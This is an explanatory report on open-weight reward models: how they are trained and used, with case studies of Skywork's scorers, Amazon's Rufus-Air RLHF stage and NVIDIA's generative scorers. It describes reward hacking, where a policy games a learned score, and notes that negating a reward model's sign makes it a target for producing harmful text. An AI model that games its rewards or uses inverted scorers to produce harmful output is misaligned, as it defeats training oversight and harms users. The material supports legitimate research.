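# Publicly Released Reward Models: Research Uses and Misuse Risks

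## What a reward model is and which ones are public

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a judgement of how good the answer is, usually a number. Developers of large language models use reward models mainly in training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its later answers score higher. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy. When the reward model has learned from people's preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

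The reward models behind the best-known chatbots are private, but since 2023 a growing number of companies and research groups have released reward models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Other teams can use these models instead of building their own, and outsiders can study which responses they score highly. Anyone can also train a language model to maximise the scores these models give, whatever the purpose.

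### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The label marks GPT-4's answer as better.

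Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the survey of the same title) that the label is only relative, so the chosen answer may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other. Human labellers often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, and developers usually reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. Other labels come from language models acting as judges. In mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, so the label doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

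Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and reports that many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense by using AI-written labels or an off-the-shelf reward model. This expense accounts for a good part of the demand for public reward models.

To get from pairs to scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

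P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 when the two scores are equal. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability that A wins is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), which is about 1/1.22, or 0.82. The model predicts that A wins about 82 comparisons in 100.

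In training, developers start with the labels and look for scores that would make them likely, by minimising a loss of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the model scores the chosen answer 1.5 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.20. If it scores the chosen answer 1.5 lower, the loss is about 1.70, and the algorithm shifts the parameters to correct the order. Developers normally build the scorer from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that computes a single number from the model's internal state at the end of the answer.

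The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score gives A and B 102.0 and 100.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the probability is still 0.82. A score of 3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and anyone using somebody else's reward model cannot compare its 3 with a 3 from a different model. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had to convert scores into ranks before they could compare how different scorers rated the same answers.

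Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probability. Doubling both leaves A ahead but widens the gap to 3.0, which raises the probability that A wins to 0.95. Multiplying both by minus one gives A a score of −2.0 and B a score of −0.5. The difference is now −1.5, so the probability that A wins is 0.18, which is 1 − 0.82. Because σ(−z) always equals 1 − σ(z), multiplying by minus one reverses the ranking of every pair and leaves the confidence of each prediction unchanged.

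Reversing a reward model's ranking requires no retraining, only a minus sign in the code that reads the score. A model that ranks answers by helpfulness can then rank them by unhelpfulness, and a model that gives low scores to harmful text can serve as a target for producing it. In practice, the lowest-scored answers may be dangerous, garbled or dull, since people reject answers for all of these reasons.

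### Scalar, generative and process reward models

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which output one number and no text. They can be small and need little compute to run. Some combine several judgements into that number. ArmoRM, described in Wang, Xiong and colleagues' model card, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, rates an answer on several objectives and then merges the ratings.

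A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives scores or a ranking. The largest public example is a 550-billion-parameter model from the chip company NVIDIA (2026). It reads a conversation and two candidate answers, gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then places the pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for predicting the scores and the ranking well.

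Users of this model can also supply a criterion in words. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the prompt asks about the weather in Los Angeles and the criterion is that a good answer should admit to having no real-time data. NVIDIA values this because its engineers can target a new weakness in training without retraining the reward model. Users can also change what the model favours by writing a sentence of English, but running it requires at least eight of NVIDIA's H200 or B200 chips, or sixteen of the older H100s.

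An ordinary chat model can do a similar job when instructed to compare two answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. A would-be misuser with access to a capable chat model already has a rough scorer, so releasing any one reward model may add less to what they can do.

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of only the whole answer. If a solution to 3 × (4 + 5) gives 4 + 5 = 9 and then 3 × 9 = 28, a good process reward model scores the first step high and the second low. Lambert explains that, in the usual set-up, each step in the training data is labelled correct (1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1), and the model learns to predict that label at the end of the step. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right, so its training data don't show where a solution went wrong. To rank whole solutions with a process reward model, a developer has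 to combine the step scores, for instance by taking the lowest.

### What people do with a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy answers many prompts and the algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score well. Left alone, the policy can wander far from the model it started as and exploit mistakes in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the policy π should maximise the average over prompts x and answers y of

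r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the starting model writes only answers A and B from the earlier example, each half the time, the trained policy writes A 82% of the time with τ = 1. Lowering τ to 0.5 weakens the penalty for drift and raises the figure to 95%. Reversing the sign of the score changes the two figures to 18% and 5%. The penalty limits training on the reversed score exactly as much as training on the intended one, and a user who has the weights chooses τ.

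Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this job in RLHF, also limits the size of each update. It normally trains an extra model alongside the policy to estimate the expected score, and an answer counts as good only if it beats that estimate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the extra model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0, so the first answer is 1.0 above average, the second is level and the last two are 0.5 below. The algorithm divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Adding a constant to all the scores again has no effect, but reversing their sign makes the algorithm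 favour the answers it would otherwise have made less likely.

Best-of-n needs no training at all. The user samples n answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score:

chosen answer = the y_j with the largest r(x, y_j), for j = 1 to n.

Malik and colleagues tried best-of-n with 113 reward models, sampling 16 answers per prompt from one language model and treating the top-scored answer as the model's reply. Best-of-n leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it requires generating n answers instead of one and scoring them all. Because it needs only samples and scores, it also works with a language model that the user can reach only through an online service.

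Reward models also rank and filter data. In rejection sampling, a developer samples several answers to each of many prompts, keeps those the reward model ranks highest, and trains on them as it would on answers written by people. Meta did this for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Others use a reward model to choose the winner and loser of new preference pairs, or to discard examples that score below a cut-off. The arbitrary constant in the scores matters when there is a cut-off, since adding 100 to every score would let everything through. Anyone who filters with someone else's reward model therefore has to set a new cut-off.

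### What a release contains

A release may include the weights, the preference data, the training code and a licence, but makers often publish only some of these. The weights alone are enough for anyone to score text and train a model against the scores on their own machines, without the maker seeing it. With the preference data, others can check which responses were preferred and train a new reward model from a different base model. With the code and settings, they can repeat or vary the training procedure.

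The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, accompanied RewardBench 2 with an unusually full release. Its *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* lists 70 checkpoints in seven sets and links to the preference data. For each base model, Ai2 publishes the best run and the runs that used other data or learning rates, so that researchers can compare them. The training library, Open Instruct, is also public.

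For a team that wants to train its own policy, a reward model's data and code may be more useful than its weights. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy were trained from different starting models, even if the reward model scored highly on the benchmark. They advise developers to use a good reward model's recipe to train one for their own policy instead of using the released checkpoint.

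Developers often reuse published preference data. The Chinese company Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs with its first series of reward models, and later removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with the test prompts of RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. Ai2 trained on the corrected set. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the company INF Tech also used it to train the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, after adding a GPT-4o label for how much better each chosen answer was. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of RewardBench's top 20 models were derived from the same base model or used very similar training data. A user who consults several public reward models may therefore get much the same judgment from each.

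NVIDIA publishes reward models that it uses to train its own language models. One is a 550-billion-parameter judge that helped train Nemotron 3 Ultra and is listed among that model's checkpoints. At the model's release, NVIDIA had already published an earlier version of the preference dataset and said it planned to publish the updated one. According to NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences*, the company trained an older scalar reward model only on HelpSteer2, a dataset under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use.

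A reward model inherits licence terms from the models and data used to build it. Ai2's Llama-based reward models fall under Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License. Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2* adds Google's Gemma terms and Alibaba's Qwen licence because the training data include text generated by other companies' models. In *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, NVIDIA binds users to Meta's licence and its acceptable-use policy. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), however, puts a much larger reward model under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no list of forbidden uses. *Qwen3 Nemotron 8B BRRM* (2025), from Featherless, a company that hosts open models, lists an NVIDIA reward model with 8 billion parameters under a licence whose name refers to internal scientific research and development.

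The table lists the main public reward models as of late 2026, with sizes in billions of parameters. NVIDIA's releases of March and June 2026 are the newest. The dates of two older NVIDIA models come from Featherless' *Llama 3 3 Nemotron Super 49B GenRM* (2025) and *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM* (2025). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists GRM, a family of small scorers, with its sizes. A dash marks a detail without a firm source.

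| Model | Maker | Date | Size | Kind | Training data | Licence | One known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (eight models) | Skywork AI; Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 0.6 to 8 | Scalar | 26 million pairs selected from 40 million | — | Best-of-n in its makers' tests |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Skywork | 2024 | 8, 27 | Scalar | Skywork's corrected set of about 80,000 pairs | — | Studies of bias |
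| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | INF Tech | 2024 | 70 | Scalar | Skywork's pairs plus strength labels | — | Study of social bias |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA | 2024 | 70 | Scalar | HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 | Training Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | NVIDIA | May 2025 | 49 | Generative | — | NVIDIA Open Model License | Ranking English chat answers |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | NVIDIA | December 2025 | 235 | Generative | — | Apache 2.0 | Training Nemotron 3 Nano |
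| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603 | NVIDIA | March 2026 | 235 | Generative | — | Apache 2.0 | Training Nemotron 3 Super |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-GenRM | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 550 | Generative | Updated version of NVIDIA's published preference set | OpenMDW 1.1 | Training Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| RewardBench 2 models (70 checkpoints) | Ai2 | 2025 | 8, 70 | Scalar | Ai2's Tulu 3 pairs, Skywork's pairs, or both | Llama 3.1, some with Gemma and Qwen terms | PPO and best-of-n experiments |
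| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 8 | Scalar, from several objectives | — | Llama 3 | Filtering and labelling data |
| GRM | Yang and colleagues | 2024 | 2, 3, 8 | Scalar | — | — | Study of value biases |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Alibaba's Qwen team | 2025 | 7, 72 | Process | Maths solutions with step labels | — | Finding errors in maths solutions |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | Skywork AI | 2024 | 1.5, 7 | Process | — | — | Ranking maths and code solutions |
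| Beaver reward and cost models | Peking University (PKU) | 2023 | 7 | Scalar, one for helpfulness and one for harm | Separate helpfulness and harm labels | — | Training PKU's Beaver chat model |
| Chai reward models | Chai Research | 2023 | — | Scalar | Signals of user engagement | — | Choosing replies in the Chai app |

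## Skywork's reward models and Amazon's reuse of one

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, has built two generations of scalar reward models from preference pairs that others had already published. In 2026 a team at Amazon used one of the second generation to finish training a 106-billion-parameter language model. Skywork described in detail how it made the reward model, and the Amazon team described which prompts the reward model could and could not handle.

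### A small set chosen from public pairs

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with seven public datasets containing about 378,000 preference pairs in total. Four of these datasets, known as Magpie, supplied 93% of the pairs. Language models wrote Magpie's prompts and answers. The public reward model ArmoRM then scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected ones.

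The team averaged the two ArmoRM scores in each Magpie pair and kept the pairs with the highest averages: the top 30% in maths, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above answers from much larger ones. The team took this for a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores before ranking. The team also filtered WildGuardMix, a safety dataset in which the preferred answer refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones. When the team trained its own reward model on all of the dataset's adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, the model's general judgement worsened more than its safety improved. The team therefore kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the model already ranked correctly.

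About 82,000 pairs remained. ArmoRM had labeled roughly 73% of them, so Skywork's first reward models learned mostly from another public reward model. The team trained two models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, using the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and found that none of seven alternative losses gave a better overall result.

The 8-billion-parameter scorer, trained on the filtered pairs, reached 92.5% on RewardBench. The same base model reached 86.9% when the team trained it on an older public mixture of 700,000 pairs, and 91.8% when they trained it on all 378,000 of Skywork's starting pairs. So choosing different datasets accounts for 4.9 points of the gain and filtering them for only 0.7, although filtering also cut the training data by nearly four-fifths. The larger scorer shows the same pattern, with 88.1% on the older mixture, 92.6% on all the starting pairs and 93.8% on the filtered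 pairs.

Other developers quickly adopted the models. The 8-billion-parameter version that Skywork retrained on its corrected data is the most-downloaded of the five dedicated reward models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. The corrected 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on RewardBench, but it averaged 71.2% over seven benchmarks in Skywork's later tests. One of them, RM-Bench, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The model picked the better answer in 42.1% of those pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

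### Forty million pairs and fewer than 20 annotators

For version 2, in 2025, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models, and over 95% are in English. The team did not trust the original labels, and used a limited amount of human labour to work out which pairs to keep.

Stage 1 began with the 80,000 pairs from version 1 and ran for eight rounds. Language models first wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators corrected the notes and chose the better answer. They could consult chat models and had to use a search engine when a pair depended on facts, but they made the final judgement themselves. Their labels formed a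 "gold" set, kept separate from a "silver" set labelled by language models.

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. It looked for gold pairs that the model had got wrong or was unsure about, and fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Let p be the probability that the model gave to the answer people preferred. The team fetched eight similar pairs if p was 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A pair with p = 0.6 brought in four more and a pair with p = 0.95 brought in one.
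3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as worked examples. The team asked each model repeatedly, combined its answers, and then combined the results across models.

Stage 1 produced about a million pairs. Stage 2 filtered the remaining tens of millions without human labelling. The team took the best reward model from Stage 1 and trained a second one only on human-verified pairs. If the best model disagreed with a pair's original label, language models judged the pair again, guided by human-labelled examples. The team kept a pair if its original label agreed with the second model and with either the best model or the language models.

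This left 26 million pairs. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and with 92% of its suggested reversals. With the 8-billion-parameter scorer from version 1 as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%.

Skywork trained seven scorers, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama models. For an eighth, experimental scorer, it added discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Across the seven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scorer averaged 85.8%. The Qwen scorer of the same size, which Amazon later used, averaged 79.3%. The best older public model, INF-ORM, averaged 73.8% with 70 billion parameters.

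### What curation added over volume

Skywork tested how much each part of this process contributed, using an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on four versions of the data, before the first round of Stage 1 and after the eighth.

| Training data | Before round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with their original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
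| Pairs selected by language models and a scorer, without human labels | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Pairs selected with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Pairs selected with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In Stage 2, adding another 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not raise the reward model's score above its starting level, whereas about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outperform INF-ORM. After the eighth round, human guidance had added 4.8 points. Reversing the discarded labels added another 4.0 points, but only 0.3 when no human labels had guided the selection. Reversing labels seems to help only if the filter can distinguish wrong labels from unclear ones.

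The people providing the "human guidance" had good tools. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the scorer by 0.4 points. Adding notes from language models raised the improvement to 1.1 points, and adding search engines and chat models as well raised it to 3.2. On objective pairs, language models alone agreed with the gold labels 75% of the time, people without tools 81%, and the full combination 93%. This comparison somewhat favors the full combination, because people with the same notes and tools had produced the gold labels.

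The procedure also affected what the reward models could learn. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences, and that a single reward model may favour certain kinds of answer where people's tastes differ. They estimate that information-seeking and coding made up 73% of the prompts, and creative writing 4.1%.

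Benchmarks for reward models measure ranking, but a scorer that ranks well may still train a policy badly. Skywork therefore trained the same policies against different scorers. A Llama policy already fine-tuned on example answers averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Training against the 8-billion-parameter scorer from version 1 lowered that to 31.6, while the Llama scorer from version 2 raised it to 40.9, slightly above the 40.2 of Meta's own chat model. Both scorers improved a Qwen policy that started at an average of 40.0, with version 1 raising it to 45.9 and version 2 to 52.3. Skywork made these measurements itself, using prompts from its own pool, but it compared the scorers under the same conditions. The test did not include the Qwen scorer that Amazon picked.

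### Why Amazon borrowed a scorer and used it last

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) aimed to publish a training recipe that other teams could repeat. They started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model that uses about 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. They trained it in eight successive stages: example conversations, reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, software work in a terminal, web search and finally RLHF.

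Programs could supply the reward in most of the middle stages by checking a mathematical answer, running code against tests or inspecting the state of a simulated system. Chat models judged some instructions and the search answers. Only the last stage used a reward model trained on preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Amazon called this stage RLHF but collected no human feedback for it, so any human preferences in it came through Skywork's model.

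The stage was meant to improve open-ended answers, which no program can mark as right or wrong. Answers had grown longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. The team wanted answers that were concise, helpful and harmless. It chose an open reward model over an in-house one to keep the stage reproducible, and because the project commissioned no new human labels.

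The team gives no reason for choosing the Qwen scorer over the Llama scorer of the same size, which averaged 6.5 points higher in Skywork's tests. Benchmark averages are an imperfect guide for choosing a scorer, though. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of training with imperfect rewards, treated ArmoRM's labels as correct. Skywork's 1-billion-parameter Llama scorer matched those labels more often than its 8-billion-parameter one did, even though the smaller scorer averages 13.5 points lower on the seven benchmarks.

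RLHF came last because Amazon ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward, and a learned score is much easier to game than a program that checks a sum. Running RLHF last shortened the time the policy spent training on the learned score. Chang and colleagues point out that this did not protect the earlier gains, because every stage changes the same parameters. There was also no later stage to repair any damage.

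### Finding prompts that the scorer could judge

Amazon considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. It removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers, then scored the remaining chosen and rejected answers with Skywork's reward model. Lengths in the table are in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

| Dataset | Pairs before and after filtering | Average score, chosen and rejected | Average length, chosen and rejected |
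|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 → 53,502 | 17.06 and 12.08 | 1,055 and 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 → 29,506 | 9.60 and 2.95 | 439 and 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 → 75,815 | −4.23 and −8.41 | 79 and 73 |

The scores have no fixed zero, so they cannot be used to tell which dataset has the best answers. The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers is more informative. It is widest for HelpSteer3, at 6.65 points, compared with 4.98 for Arena and 4.18 for HH-RLHF. A team going by the gap alone would have picked HelpSteer3.

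In training, however, the reward rose slowly with HelpSteer3's prompts, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's broad and complicated instructions, which the scorer could not judge consistently. The wide gap in the table came from a fixed set of answers by other writers. In training, the scorer had to rank several answers from the same policy, which were probably much more alike.

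Training on unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts also hurt performance, mainly in coding and instruction following, which was the reason for the filter. The filter screened the dataset's answers, although training used only the prompts. It presumably helped by removing prompts whose answers were broken.

The scorer was also unsuitable for prompts with many explicit requirements and for tasks that involve tools, because it could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints. This weakness was partly visible in Skywork's published results. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction following, the Qwen scorer got 49.1% and the Llama scorer got 66.2%. The Qwen scorer got 94.0% on safety and 77.0% on maths.

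Amazon chose the 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts and did not train on that dataset's answers or preference labels. In each iteration, the policy generated five answers to each of 768 prompts, Skywork's model scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. The released model comes from iteration 29. If every iteration drew new prompts, the run had used about 22,000 prompts by then, less than a third of the set.

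A linear length penalty lowered the scores of overlong answers, but only if the raw score was positive. The scorer's zero point is arbitrary, so this cutoff is too.

### What the last stage changed

Chang and colleagues measured the result on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 compared each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model won. The judge needed to be independent of Skywork because a policy that had only learned to get high scores from Skywork's reward model would show a rising reward, even on new prompts, without giving better answers.

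| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air before RLHF | 83.06 | 38.56 |
| Rufus-Air after RLHF | 89.05 | 52.97 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 54.6 | 45.4 |

GLM-4.5-Air is the vendor's own finished model from the same base as Rufus-Air, and INTELLECT-3 is another team's model from that base. Rufus-Air was already far ahead of both on hard prompts before the last stage, which used Skywork's reward model, so that stage added only six points to its lead. The stage had a larger effect on creative writing, where it closed about two-thirds of the gap to GLM-4.5-Air. Rufus-Air still finished seven points behind, and Creative Writing is the only reported benchmark on which it trails GLM-4.5-Air.

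The training seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. Its score on a test of instruction following rose from 80.0 to 80.7. On two sets of competition maths problems, one score fell from 85.0 to 83.75 and the other stayed at 90.0. The effect on software work is less clear, because the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, fell from 67.8 to 65.6 over the last two stages and Amazon did not test it in between. The team also wanted harmless answers, but its listed benchmarks include no safety test, so they don't show whether the scorer helped with that.

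Amazon reported no run with a different reward model, so its before-and-after figures measure only the combined effect of the whole stage, including the scorer, the prompts and the length penalty. Chang and colleagues say they have not tried a reward model tuned for style, which would be the natural next experiment given the creative writing result. Creative writing makes up a small share of Skywork's data, so the scorer is a plausible cause of that result. But the chat-style HH-RLHF prompts may be equally responsible, and no one has run the comparison that would tell the two apart. The policy and the scorer also came from different base models, a mismatch that lowered PPO results in Ai2's experiments. Amazon evidently still got useful gains, though perhaps smaller ones than a GLM-based scorer would have given.

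### Length and controversy in other training runs

Another training run from 2026 suggests that the length penalty was a sensible precaution. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* trained a policy on prompts from a public set of Arena votes, using Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama scorer as the reward. To keep training stable, it passed the raw score through a logistic curve set relative to a reference answer. In the simplest such curve, an answer 3 points above the reference gets 0.95 and one 6 points above gets 0.998, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. Training still produced substantial length bias on chat tasks. The paper's own method, which curbs length by rescaling rewards within each group of answers, did better.

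Some of this bias may come from the scorers themselves. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the correlation between Skywork's scores and answer length on RewardBench 2. On its scale, 0 means no relation and 1 means that longer answers always score higher. The correlation was about 0.30 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen scorer and about 0.27 for the Llama scorer. A good scorer could also show some correlation, because longer answers are sometimes better. But a policy trained on these scores will lengthen its answers whether or not the extra text is useful.

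*Apertus* (2025), which describes a Swiss open language model, reports that its developers used the same Llama scorer only for answers to uncontroversial prompts, reasoning that people broadly agree about what makes a good answer to most questions. Amazon, by contrast, avoided using the scorer on complicated instructions. Skywork's annotation rules support the Apertus team's decision to exclude contested topics, since they gave contested pairs the lowest priority.

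### What the loan saved

Skywork's figures give a rough idea of what Amazon avoided. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, for a total of $8,000 to $80,000. This total is far below the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller contract with a data vendor, though it excludes the authors' own unpaid labelling, the fees for language models and the 64 H800 chips on which Skywork trained the scorers. Saving nine months probably mattered more to a company of Amazon's size than saving the money.

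Amazon still had to find out what the scorer could judge, which took an analysis of three datasets and several failed training runs. It published those failures, so later teams that use a Skywork scorer can avoid some of them.

A team with access to strong chat models could have obtained judgements of similar quality without Skywork. Liu and colleagues pooled the verdicts of all the language models that had helped with their labelling. The pooled verdicts averaged 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 85.8% of their 8-billion-parameter Llama scorer. The group did better than the scorer on questions with a correct answer and worse on most tests of preference. The release mainly makes each judgement much cheaper, for careful and careless users alike. Rufus-Air's last stage needed 3,840 judgements at every iteration, and Amazon ran the scorer on a single server with eight chips.

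## NVIDIA's release of the reward models behind its own language models

NVIDIA builds reward models to train its own language models, and publishes them along with much of their training data and an account of how it used them. Its first large reward model, released in 2024, was the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA also used to filter synthetic data. Since December 2025, it has released a generative reward model for each of its Nemotron 3 language models (Nano, Super and Ultra).

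### Human comparisons and the move to generative scorers

Many of the human judgements behind these reward models come from HelpSteer, a series of datasets that NVIDIA began publishing in November 2023. The preference set published in October 2024 contained 9,125 comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which has 40,476 comparisons of answers from 17 language models.

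More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to compare scientific answers and software engineering experience to compare code. Three to five people judged each pair of answers independently. NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Annotators could search the web but could not consult language models, whereas Skywork's annotators did better when chat models helped them. NVIDIA also removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so a reward model needs other data to learn about harmful requests.

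Wang and colleagues trained one scalar reward model on the English parts of the dataset and another on the multilingual part. The multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%), largely because it was less biased toward long answers. When the wrong answer in a pair was the longer one, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

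The team then used each scorer to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta that scored 62.4 on the first version of Arena-Hard. Training with the English scorer raised this to 87.0, but training with the multilingual scorer raised it only to 69.8. Arena-Hard's judge is a language model that may also favour long answers. The English scorer evidently worked on HelpSteer3's prompts, which Chang and colleagues had found too complicated for Skywork's scorer. Both the English scorer and Skywork's are scalar, but NVIDIA's was trained on HelpSteer3's pairs.

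The team also trained a 49-billion-parameter generative scorer. Trained on the whole dataset, it scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 78.5% for a scalar scorer. The two started from different base models, though, and each generative judgement took more than 100 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues thought the extra computation made generative scorers much less practical for RLHF, but seven months later NVIDIA was using one almost five times as large for that purpose.

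### Training a model to give verdicts

The larger scorer helped to train Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model with about 32 billion parameters. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA built the scorer from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. It works like the later Ultra scorer. It writes about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 to 6, where low rankings favour the first answer. In its card for the later Super scorer, NVIDIA (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for 1 + 2 and gets the answers 4 and 3. A sensible verdict would be scores of 1 and 5 and a ranking of 6.

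NVIDIA trained the scorer with GRPO. For each pair in the training data, the scorer wrote eight verdicts, and each verdict earned a reward of

R = −10F − |h₁ − H₁| − |h₂ − H₂| − |k − K|.

Here h₁ and h₂ are the helpfulness scores in the verdict, k is its ranking, and the corresponding capital letters are the correct values according to the training data. F is 1 if the verdict breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A perfect verdict therefore gets a reward of 0, and any other verdict gets less. Suppose the correct scores are 2 and 4, with a ranking of 5. A verdict with scores of 3 and 4 and a ranking of 4 gets −2. A verdict that ranks the worse answer higher, with scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2, gets −7.

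The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, the public Arena votes and a synthetic safety set. NVIDIA trained the reward model on every pair in both orders so that it would not learn to favour the answer that came first.

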